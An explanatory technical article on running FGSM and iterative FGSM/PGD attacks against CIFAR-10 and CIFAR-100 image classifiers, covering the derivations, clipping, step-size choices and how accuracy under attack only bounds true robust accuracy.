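# FGSM and iterative FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers: how they are run and what accuracy under attack shows

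## What is being measured

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image, in a way a person would hardly notice, to make a neural network mislabel it. Its iterative version (I-FGSM) does this in many smaller steps. Researchers run both on networks that classify small photographs from two public collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and report the percentage of test images that the network still labels correctly. They usually read that percentage as a sign of robustness. It is easy to compute, but its reliability depends on how close it is to the network's accuracy under the worst possible alterations of the same size, which is infeasible to compute for any network of ordinary size.

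### The images and the classifier

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton built CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by labelling parts of a larger collection called 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky's dataset page, each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32×32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with exactly 1,000 test images in each. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images in each. Many of its classes are similar. For example, beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale all belong to the aquatic mammals superclass. Random guessing would be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 1% accurate on CIFAR-100.

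A computer represents such an image as 3,072 numbers, since each of its 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Most software rescales these values to run from 0 to 1. In this literature, a "pixel value" is one of the 3,072 numbers, not the colour of a whole pixel.

A classifier is a function that turns those 3,072 numbers into one probability per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Inside it are adjustable numbers, the weights, which training sets. Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write it as

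$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class $y$ of image $x$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, that is, the rate at which the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. The software then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

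FGSM and related attacks hold the weights fixed and change the image. Inkawhich (2018) explains in the PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* that backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as well as the weights. This input gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether to raise or lower that value to increase the loss.

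The attacker's goal is a wrong predicted label, and the loss is only a smooth proxy for that. A loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct prediction, because the true class then has more than half of the probability. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error. Between these values the prediction can be right or wrong, so an attack can raise the loss on an image considerably without changing the predicted label. On CIFAR-100, this range extends up to log 100 (about 4.61).

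### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

In the broad sense used by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an adversarial example is any input that someone has designed to make a machine learning system err. Work on CIFAR uses a narrower notion: a test image that the classifier labels correctly, plus a small perturbation after which it does not. The requirement that the original be correctly labelled matters. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, regard the concept as meaningless without it, since an image that the classifier already mislabels needs no attacker. Any wrong label counts as success. (Targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong label, also exist.)

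The size of a perturbation is usually measured by its L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum this norm may reach. At ε = 8/255, the common setting for both datasets, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once. The budget is meant to be small enough that the original label stays correct. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a frog with one of a truck, and the test would be pointless.

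*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how a change of only 3% per value can do much harm. Suppose the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR image at 8/255, $\varepsilon n$ is about 96, so the imperceptible changes together have the same effect as moving 96 average inputs across their entire range. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

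### True robust accuracy, and why an attack only bounds it

Suppose that $c(x)$ is the class that the network predicts for image $x$. The ideal measure of robustness on a test set of $N$ images is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum runs over every perturbation δ in the budget, so an image contributes 1 only if none of them causes an error. This is the true robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, define robust accuracy in this way and then point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Brute force is certainly no help. If pixel values stay whole numbers, each can take up to 17 settings at ε = 8/255,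 which makes about $10^{3780}$ candidate images for one photograph.

An attack tries a tiny number of these candidates. FGSM tries one. Whatever the procedure, it ends by handing over a single perturbation per image, and the accuracy under attack is the formula above with that perturbation in place of the minimum. No single member of a set can lie below the set's minimum, so accuracy under attack can never be lower than true robust accuracy. It is an upper bound. (So is clean accuracy, the score on unmodified images, because "change nothing" is also a perturbation within the budget. It is just a very loose one.)

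A made-up test set of five images shows how the bound behaves.

| Image | Unmodified | After FGSM | After I-FGSM | Worst perturbation in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Ship | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Cat | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Deer | right | right | right | wrong |
| Truck | right | right | right | right |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **60%** | **60%** | **20%** |

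FGSM finds the error on the ship but misses the one on the cat, and I-FGSM does the reverse. I-FGSM is usually the stronger attack, but it follows a different path and can fail where the single step succeeds. Each attack on its own leaves 60% accuracy. Running both and counting an image as misclassified if either attack succeeds on it gives 40%, which is a tighter bound. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count. Neither attack found the harmful perturbation that exists for the deer, so their outputs don't distinguish the deer from the truck, for which no such perturbation exists.

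Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, so low scores are far more informative than high ones. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% under attack at 8/255. Its true robust accuracy at 8/255 must therefore also be 0%. A score of 60% would have been compatible with any true value from 0% to 60%. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, found that measured accuracy can be almost that far above the true value in practice, because stronger attacks cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

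A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines *certified accuracy* as the share of images for which the proof succeeds. The network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For most networks the lower bound is not much use because, as Croce and colleagues note, certificates often understate robustness badly unless the network was trained with certification in mind.

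Many papers use the term "robust accuracy" loosely, for accuracy under a particular attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, applies it to accuracy under FGSM and under several iterative attacks on both CIFAR datasets, so one model has several "robust accuracies". Salvatore and colleagues are more careful. They define the term as the ideal quantity, estimate it with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, and state that the estimate is an upper bound. A reader who sees the term in a table should assume that it means accuracy under whichever attack the paper used.

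### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's architecture, weights and gradients. Plain FGSM requires this access because it uses the input gradient.

"Black-box" covers two kinds of attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial images on a surrogate, a separate model that they fully control, and then submits those images to the target. They never see the target's gradients, though they may know its training data and roughly what kind of network it is. In a query attack, the attacker sends chosen inputs to the target and builds the perturbation from its outputs, which are either the probabilities for all classes or only the predicted label.

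All of these attackers search within the same perturbation budget, so the accuracy measured under each is an upper bound on the same true robust accuracy. Transfer attacks usually give the looser bound. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported 46% accuracy for its CIFAR-10 model against a strong white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks. The 64% is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a better-informed attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence, following the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

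### Natural and adversarial training

Natural training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on unmodified images. It does not train the network to keep its predictions stable when those images change slightly.

Adversarial training attacks the current model at every step, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as finding the weights $\theta$ that minimise the expected maximum loss over perturbations $\delta$, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$. The attack approximately solves the inner maximisation.

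### Where the methods came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label, and succeeded for every network they studied and every sample they tried. Many of the resulting images also caused errors in other networks, including ones trained on entirely different data. Transfer attacks rely on this property.

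The optimiser was too slow to use inside a training loop. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with FGSM, which needs one gradient computation per image, and this made adversarial training practical. They trained on an even mix of clean and FGSM-perturbed images, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested with the same attack they had trained on, a practice that later caused many problems. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the iterative version in 2016, as the "basic iterative method", while studying whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. Mądry and colleagues then ran the iterative attack from many random starting points, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD), and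 trained against it.

### Why CIFAR is still in use

Ordinary classification on these datasets is nearly solved. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the best standard models reach 99.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100. Papers from 2026 still test attacks on both datasets. For example, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses PGD with 10 and 20 steps.

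The computation required is a large part of the reason. An iterative attack needs a forward and a backward pass through the network at every step, for every image. Doldo and colleagues calculate that a single 1,000-step evaluation on ImageNet, the standard large image dataset, takes as many passes as 100 epochs of training on it. A CIFAR image has about one forty-ninth as many input values as an ImageNet image at the usual resolution, but computation is still a constraint. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attacks only a quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation, and *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) omits standard deviations for its larger networks because repeating adversarial training would have taken too much computation.

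Using these datasets also makes results easier to compare. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) credits fixed budgets such as 8/255, common datasets and public leaderboards with making image robustness results comparable, after years in which defences were repeatedly broken soon after release. Bunzel counts 98 CIFAR-10 models and 38 CIFAR-100 models on the RobustBench leaderboards at that budget, so a new method can be compared with them immediately. Having both datasets is also useful because they have the same resolution but very different numbers of classes, and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses them as two such settings.

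The problem is still open. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the 38 CIFAR-100 models average 32.12% under attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem but defend working on it. They argue that researchers who cannot make progress on a precisely stated problem have little hope with the vaguer ones that language models pose.

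## Running the fast gradient sign method

FGSM computes one gradient and takes one step. Given an image $x$ with label $y$, a network with weights $\theta$ and a perturbation budget ε, it produces

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function turns each entry of the input gradient $\nabla_x J$ into +1 or −1, or into 0 in the rare case that the entry is exactly zero. Nearly every pixel value therefore moves up or down by the entire budget.

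### Deriving the step

The attacker is looking for the perturbation $\eta$ that raises the loss most, with no entry larger than ε in magnitude. For a deep network that problem is too hard to solve exactly, so FGSM replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the original image:

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{3072} g_i\,\eta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

The attacker can't change $J(x)$, but can choose each $\eta_i$ separately because it appears in only one term of the sum. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) call this property separability in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*. The best choice is $+\varepsilon$ if $g_i$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ if it is negative. Either way the term contributes $\varepsilon|g_i|$, so no perturbation in the budget can raise the linear approximation by more than $\varepsilon\sum|g_i|$.

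The size of $g_i$ affects how much changing a pixel value raises the loss, but not how far the value should move, because the L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately. (A limit on Euclidean length applies to all the changes together, so the best step is proportional to the gradient.) The sign function is easy to omit by mistake when copying the formula. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used attack library, prints the formula without it. Code that followed the printed version would move each pixel value by ε times its gradient entry, which is usually a small fraction of the allowed ε.

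For logistic regression with classes $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the step is exact. The loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y(w\cdot x + b)})$, is curved, but it depends on the image only through $y(w\cdot x+b)$ and rises whenever that number falls. The attacker therefore only has to lower that number as far as possible, and $\eta = -\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ does so. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The step is no longer exact for a linear model with three or more classes, because each class has its own weight vector and one perturbation usually cannot line up with all of them.

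In a deep network the gradient also changes as the image moves. The true rise in the loss is

$$J(x+\eta) - J(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla_x J(\theta, x + t\eta, y)\cdot\eta\;dt,$$

and FGSM knows the integrand only at $t = 0$. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proves that FGSM must raise the loss of such a network if ε is so small that no unit switches between the two states, since the network is then exactly linear along the whole step. At 8/255 many units do switch. The step is still the best possible one if the gradient stays constant throughout the budget, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out, but otherwise it can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*,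 ran a one-step attack on an ordinary ImageNet network. Accuracy was 27.2% at 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255, so doubling the budget made the attack slightly weaker.

### Why thousands of tiny changes add up

Suppose that a two-class model's output is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, and that every weight has magnitude 0.01, with mixed signs. At ε = 8/255, a perturbation whose signs all match the weights moves the output by

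$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. The average effect is zero, and one standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The two perturbations are equally large by any measure of size, but the aligned one has about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) the effect of a typical random one. If the output starts at 0.7, the model gives the right class a probability of 67%. The aligned perturbation lowers the output to −0.26 and the probability to 43%, so the model misclassifies the image. A typical random perturbation leaves the probability between 66% and 67%. Fewer than one in 60 million random sign patterns would have even a tenth of the aligned perturbation's effect.

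The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. In the toy model, correct signs on 30% of the inputs and random signs on the rest would still move the output by about 0.29 on average. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran this kind of "noisy FGSM" on networks for three datasets, including CIFAR-10, using 1,000 random images from each. Correct signs for the 30% of entries with the largest gradients were enough to make each network mislabel about 70% of the images. This helps black-box attackers, who have to estimate the gradient.

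### The procedure, step by step

1. Put the network in evaluation mode. Two common components behave differently during training: dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using statistics of the current batch of images. In evaluation mode, dropout does nothing and batch normalisation uses stored statistics. If the attacker forgets this step, the gradient belongs to a randomly altered network, and the perturbation for one image depends on which other images share its batch.
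2. Load the image with its values between 0 and 1, and tell the software to track the gradient with respect to it.
3. Run the network forward and compute the loss on the chosen label.
4. Run backpropagation all the way to the image.
5. Take the sign of each gradient entry, multiply by ε and add the result to the image.
6. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
7. Run the network again on the clipped image and compare its prediction with the true label.

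The last step is necessary because the linear approximation only predicts a higher loss. An attack succeeds only if the network mislabels the finished image.

A pixel value of 250 rescales to 250/255, or about 0.980. If its gradient entry is +0.002, the sign is +1, so the attack adds 8/255 and gets 258/255, which is outside the valid range. Clipping reduces this to 255/255, so the value rises by 5 levels instead of 8. With a gradient entry of −0.002, it would drop the full 8 levels, to 242. The derivation still holds with clipping, because the permitted range for this value is now 242 to 255 and the sign still gives the better end. But the attack loses some strength on images with large white or black areas. Clipping is optional in the CleverHans library that Papernot and colleagues describe, and code that omits it tests the network on inputs that are not valid images.

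Inkawhich's tutorial code follows the same order on MNIST digits. It undoes the network's input normalisation before adding ε and reapplies it afterwards, so ε stays in pixel units. It skips images that the network already mislabels, but still counts them as errors because it divides by all 10,000 test images. It also includes a run at ε = 0, where the accuracy, 98.73%, has to equal the clean accuracy. Comparing the two checks the loading and normalisation code.

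Making one adversarial image takes one forward and one backward pass, and scoring it takes one more forward pass. Attacking the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes 10,000 backward passes, while an iterative attack with ten steps takes 100,000. Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the score with the library version and every parameter value, because high accuracy may only reflect a weak implementation of the attack.

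### Which label to use

FGSM usually computes the gradient of the loss for the true label. The attack then pushes the image away from the correct class, and the score is the network's accuracy against an attacker who knows that class. However, a network trained on FGSM images can learn to recognise the true label from the perturbation itself, an effect called label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommend using the label that the network predicts for the clean image.

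The true-label and predicted-label versions of the attack produce identical images whenever the network classifies the original correctly, because the two labels are then the same. When the network misclassifies the original, the predicted-label version moves the image away from a wrong label and may cause the network to classify it correctly. For a network with 95% clean accuracy, the two versions' scores can therefore differ by at most 5 percentage points. The scores are identical if the evaluation counts initially misclassified images as errors even when the attack corrects them, as Inkawhich's does.

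The targeted version reverses the sign:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{\text{target}})\big).$$

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss on the target label. Kurakin and colleagues used as the target either a random class or the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, and the ImageNet figures above come from the lowest-probability version. The attack can be scored by the share of images that the network assigns to the target class, which measures how far the attacker controls the output, or by the share that it still labels correctly, which is comparable with ordinary FGSM. With two classes the targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, since pushing away from one class is pushing towards the other, but they generally differ with 10 or 100 classes, where a single step can easily cause a wrong label without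 reaching the target.

### Random noise as a control

Accuracy may drop under FGSM because the network is sensitive to any disturbance of that size. A researcher can test this by replacing the gradient with random numbers before taking the sign, so that every value moves up or down by exactly ε at random. Kurakin and colleagues include this among their one-step methods. Random signs make a better control than noise drawn evenly between −ε and +ε, whose Euclidean length is on average only about 58% of FGSM's. If accuracy stays near its clean level under random signs but collapses under FGSM, the direction of the perturbation caused the drop. If the two scores are similar, the gradient was of little use to the attack, and the researcher should check for problems in the code or the network's gradients before concluding that the network is robust.

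Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, ran a thorough version of this control, though they measured perturbation size by Euclidean length. They trained a separate two-class network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, with a median test accuracy of 95.8%. A gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each successfully attacked image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the size of the smallest successful attack. At up to twice that size, at least one random perturbation changed the label for only 0.17% of these images. The share was 2.57% at five times that size and 40.57% at ten times.

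Sutton and colleagues explain this with a theorem that near a flat decision boundary, the chance of random noise crossing the boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. The effect is in the direction the theorem predicts, but smaller. If the boundary were flat and as far away as the attack suggested, the chance that at least one of 2,000 draws at ten times the size would cross it would be about 1 in 30,000, not 40%. Either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attack missed nearer points on them.

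Training on random noise does little to protect a network from FGSM, for the same reason that random noise is a weak attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random ±ε changes, and FGSM still caused an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

### Does near-linearity cause adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear model to argue that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers choose units such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train, but a network that responds linearly to 3,072 inputs adds up the effects of 3,072 small changes. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets, scattered through the space of images as densely as rational numbers among the reals, and had attributed them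 to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

They had some evidence. When they moved an MNIST image along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed in long straight segments and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε, which suggests that the misclassified region is not a small pocket. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points and so is far from linear, still mislabelled 55.4% of FGSM images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for an ordinary network. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) plots the decision boundaries of a CIFAR-10 network around random images, and they look roughly straight. However, each plot covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions, and a boundary can be straight even where the loss is not linear.

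Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the dimension argument. The effect of the perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but so does the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ that it has to overturn, so the ratio stays constant. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 and retrained a linear classifier. Making it mislabel 99% of test digits took perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no more fragile with fifty times as many inputs.

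Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The right half of each image is black in one class and white in the other, and the left half is always noise. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half grey, which anyone would notice. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Their explanation is that a decision boundary can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data, without reducing accuracy on natural images.

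I think this objection succeeds against part of the argument.

It shows that extra resolution alone does not make a classifier fragile. An aligned perturbation still has a larger effect than random noise, by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. The dimension argument explains why direction matters so much, but not why the decision boundaries of trained networks lie so close to natural images.

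Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity hypothesis directly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and their algorithm finds every point where a straight line through image space passes from one piece to the next. The line from an image to its FGSM counterpart crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas the strictest reading of the hypothesis would put both images on the same piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the hypothesis only needs the gradient to stay roughly constant, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line and found an average error above 250%.

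That is strong evidence against the linear approximation as a description of the network, but weaker evidence against FGSM's direction. By the integral above, the loss rises as long as the gradients along the path point, on balance, the same way as $\eta$, even if they otherwise differ greatly from the first gradient. Theory on networks with random, untrained weights leads to a similar distinction. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves the result in its title, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends it to deeper networks by showing that they are nearly linear around an input. But *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proves that adversarial examples lie along the gradient without showing that the network is nearly linear.

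Robust networks turn out to be more linear than ordinary ones, which is the harder problem for the hypothesis because Goodfellow and colleagues expected resistance to come from nonlinearity. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces around images in networks with robust training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's measurements agree. They measured "gradient alignment", the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, which equals 1 for a linear loss. During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, one network became highly nonlinear, with its alignment falling from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and its accuracy under PGD fell to 0% at the same time.

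Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that the field has no consensus on why networks are vulnerable. They propose that the cause is networks storing more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions. In toy models, changing either the overlap or the robustness changed the other, but in a full-sized network they showed only that adversarial training changes the overlap. Salvatore and colleagues instead propose an explanation based on the regions of image space that a network confidently assigns to each class. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these regions extend in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class span roughly 20, so any image lies close to the region for every class. Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional regions correlated with higher robustness, but a common cause could explain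 both.

The linear hypothesis is still used. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which studies how to alter images so that networks cannot learn from them, uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is. By that measure, robust networks would count as the least linear, the opposite of what Sotoudeh and Thakur found by counting linear pieces.

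## Running the iterative version

FGSM takes its whole step using one gradient, so it can overshoot. I-FGSM instead takes a small step, computes a new gradient at the resulting image, and repeats.

### The update and its clipping rule

Kurakin and colleagues define the attack on pixel values from 0 to 255:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}.$$

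The gradient comes from the current image $x_t$. The step size α is the change to each pixel value in one iteration, typically one or two levels out of 255. The clipping rule treats each pixel value $i$ separately:

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'\}_i = \min\big\{255,\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; x'_i\}\big\}.$$

The inner maximum raises any value below 0 or below $x_i - \varepsilon$. The outer minimum lowers any value above 255 or above $x_i + \varepsilon$. The $\varepsilon$ limits are centred on the original image $x$, not on the previous iterate, so the total change to any value never exceeds $\varepsilon$, however many steps the attack takes.

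Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and its gradient entry stays positive. The value moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. If the gradient entry then turns negative, the next step takes the value back to 126. I-FGSM can therefore undo an early move in the wrong direction, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step.

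With α = ε and a single iteration, the update is just FGSM with clipping.

### What PGD adds, and what papers call it

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a general method for optimising under constraints, takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest permitted point. Under an L∞ limit, clipping each value separately gives that point, so I-FGSM is a form of PGD. Mądry and colleagues also describe it this way, and they keep the sign function because it makes the step size simpler to choose.

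Their version adds a random start. Before the first step, the attacker adds a random number between −ε and +ε to each pixel value. The attacker can then restart the whole procedure from several random points and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Restarting plain I-FGSM on an ordinary network would be pointless because every run would follow the same path.

Papers use the name PGD inconsistently. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025), a study of adversarial training, describes PGD as starting from the unmodified image, which makes it I-FGSM. But its training algorithm starts from the image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) credits PGD to Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 paper on the basic iterative method (BIM), which had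 no random start. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses PGD for an attack that starts at a random point inside the budget.

A reader comparing two "PGD" scores needs to know the starting point, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, which matter more than the attack's name. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), BIM, PGD and a variant with momentum are unlikely to give very different results. Reporting all three therefore adds little to reporting one.

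### Overshooting, in one pixel and on ImageNet

Take an image with a single pixel value, and let the loss after a change of δ be

$$L(\delta) = \delta(6 - \delta) = 9 - (\delta - 3)^2.$$

A real cross-entropy loss can't be negative, but only differences in loss matter here. The loss is 0 at the original image and peaks at 9, where δ = 3. The gradient is $6 - 2\delta$, which is positive at δ = 0, so the attacker's first step always increases δ. With ε = 8, what happens next depends on the step size.

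| Step size | Path of δ | Loss along the path |
|---|---|---|
| 8, one step (FGSM) | 0, 8 | 0, −16 |
| 4 | 0, 4, 0, 4, … | 0, 8, 0, 8, … |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 2, 4, … | 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, … |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 8, 9 |

FGSM moves in the right direction but goes far past the peak, leaving the loss lower than on the clean image. Steps of 1 happen to land exactly on the peak and stop there because the gradient is zero. Starting from 0.4, they would alternate between 2.4 and 3.4 forever, because the sign function discards the gradient's size, so the steps don't shrink near the peak. Smaller steps would get closer to the peak.

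Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack on ImageNet overshoots in the same way. When it targeted the least likely class, an ordinary network's accuracy was 30.8%, 27.2%, 27.2% and 29.5% at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16. The rise from 27.2% to 29.5%, about 1,150 of the 50,000 test images, is far too large to be chance, so the attack grew weaker when the budget doubled. With small steps, the same attack reduced accuracy to 23.3%, 5.5%, 1.8% and 0.7% at the same four budgets.

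Small steps do not make every attack strong, however. On the same kind of network, untargeted I-FGSM left accuracy at 31.4%, 28.1%, 26.4% and 25.9% at those four budgets. The targeted attack's 0.7% at ε = 16 proves that harmful perturbations existed for nearly all of the images, so untargeted I-FGSM failed to find them for about a quarter of the test set. Kurakin and colleagues observed that the untargeted method stops improving as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, seven steps of untargeted PGD reduced accuracy to 4.1% on one of Mądry and colleagues' naturally trained networks, compared with 32.7% under FGSM.

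### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

The steps must add up to at least the budget ($\alpha T \ge \varepsilon$), or no pixel value can reach the edge of its permitted range. They should add up to considerably more, because some values first move in the wrong direction and have to reverse, and because the attack needs more steps to converge after values reach the edge. A random start can increase the distance to 2ε, since a value may start at −ε and have to reach +ε.

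Several rules are in use. At ε = 8 they give the following settings, in pixel levels.

| Source | α | T | Total travel αT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 10 (1.25ε) |
| Mądry and colleagues, training | 2 | 7 | 14 (1.75ε) |
| Mądry and colleagues, hardest test | 2 | 20 | 40 (5ε) |
| Khan and colleagues | 1 | 20 | 20 (2.5ε) |
| Mahdi and colleagues, strongest PGD test | 2.55 | 40 | 102 (12.75ε) |

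Kurakin and colleagues fixed α at 1 and took $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps. They chose this number heuristically, to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. It leaves very few steps to spare. At ε = 8, the formula gives 10 steps, so a pixel value that takes one step in the wrong direction can still reach the far edge (−1 + 9 = 8), but one that takes two gets no further than 6.

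Mądry and colleagues' seven steps of size 2 have a similar limit, since a perturbation that starts at −8 can only reach +6. This matters less in training than in a test, because in training the attack runs again each time the network sees an image. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

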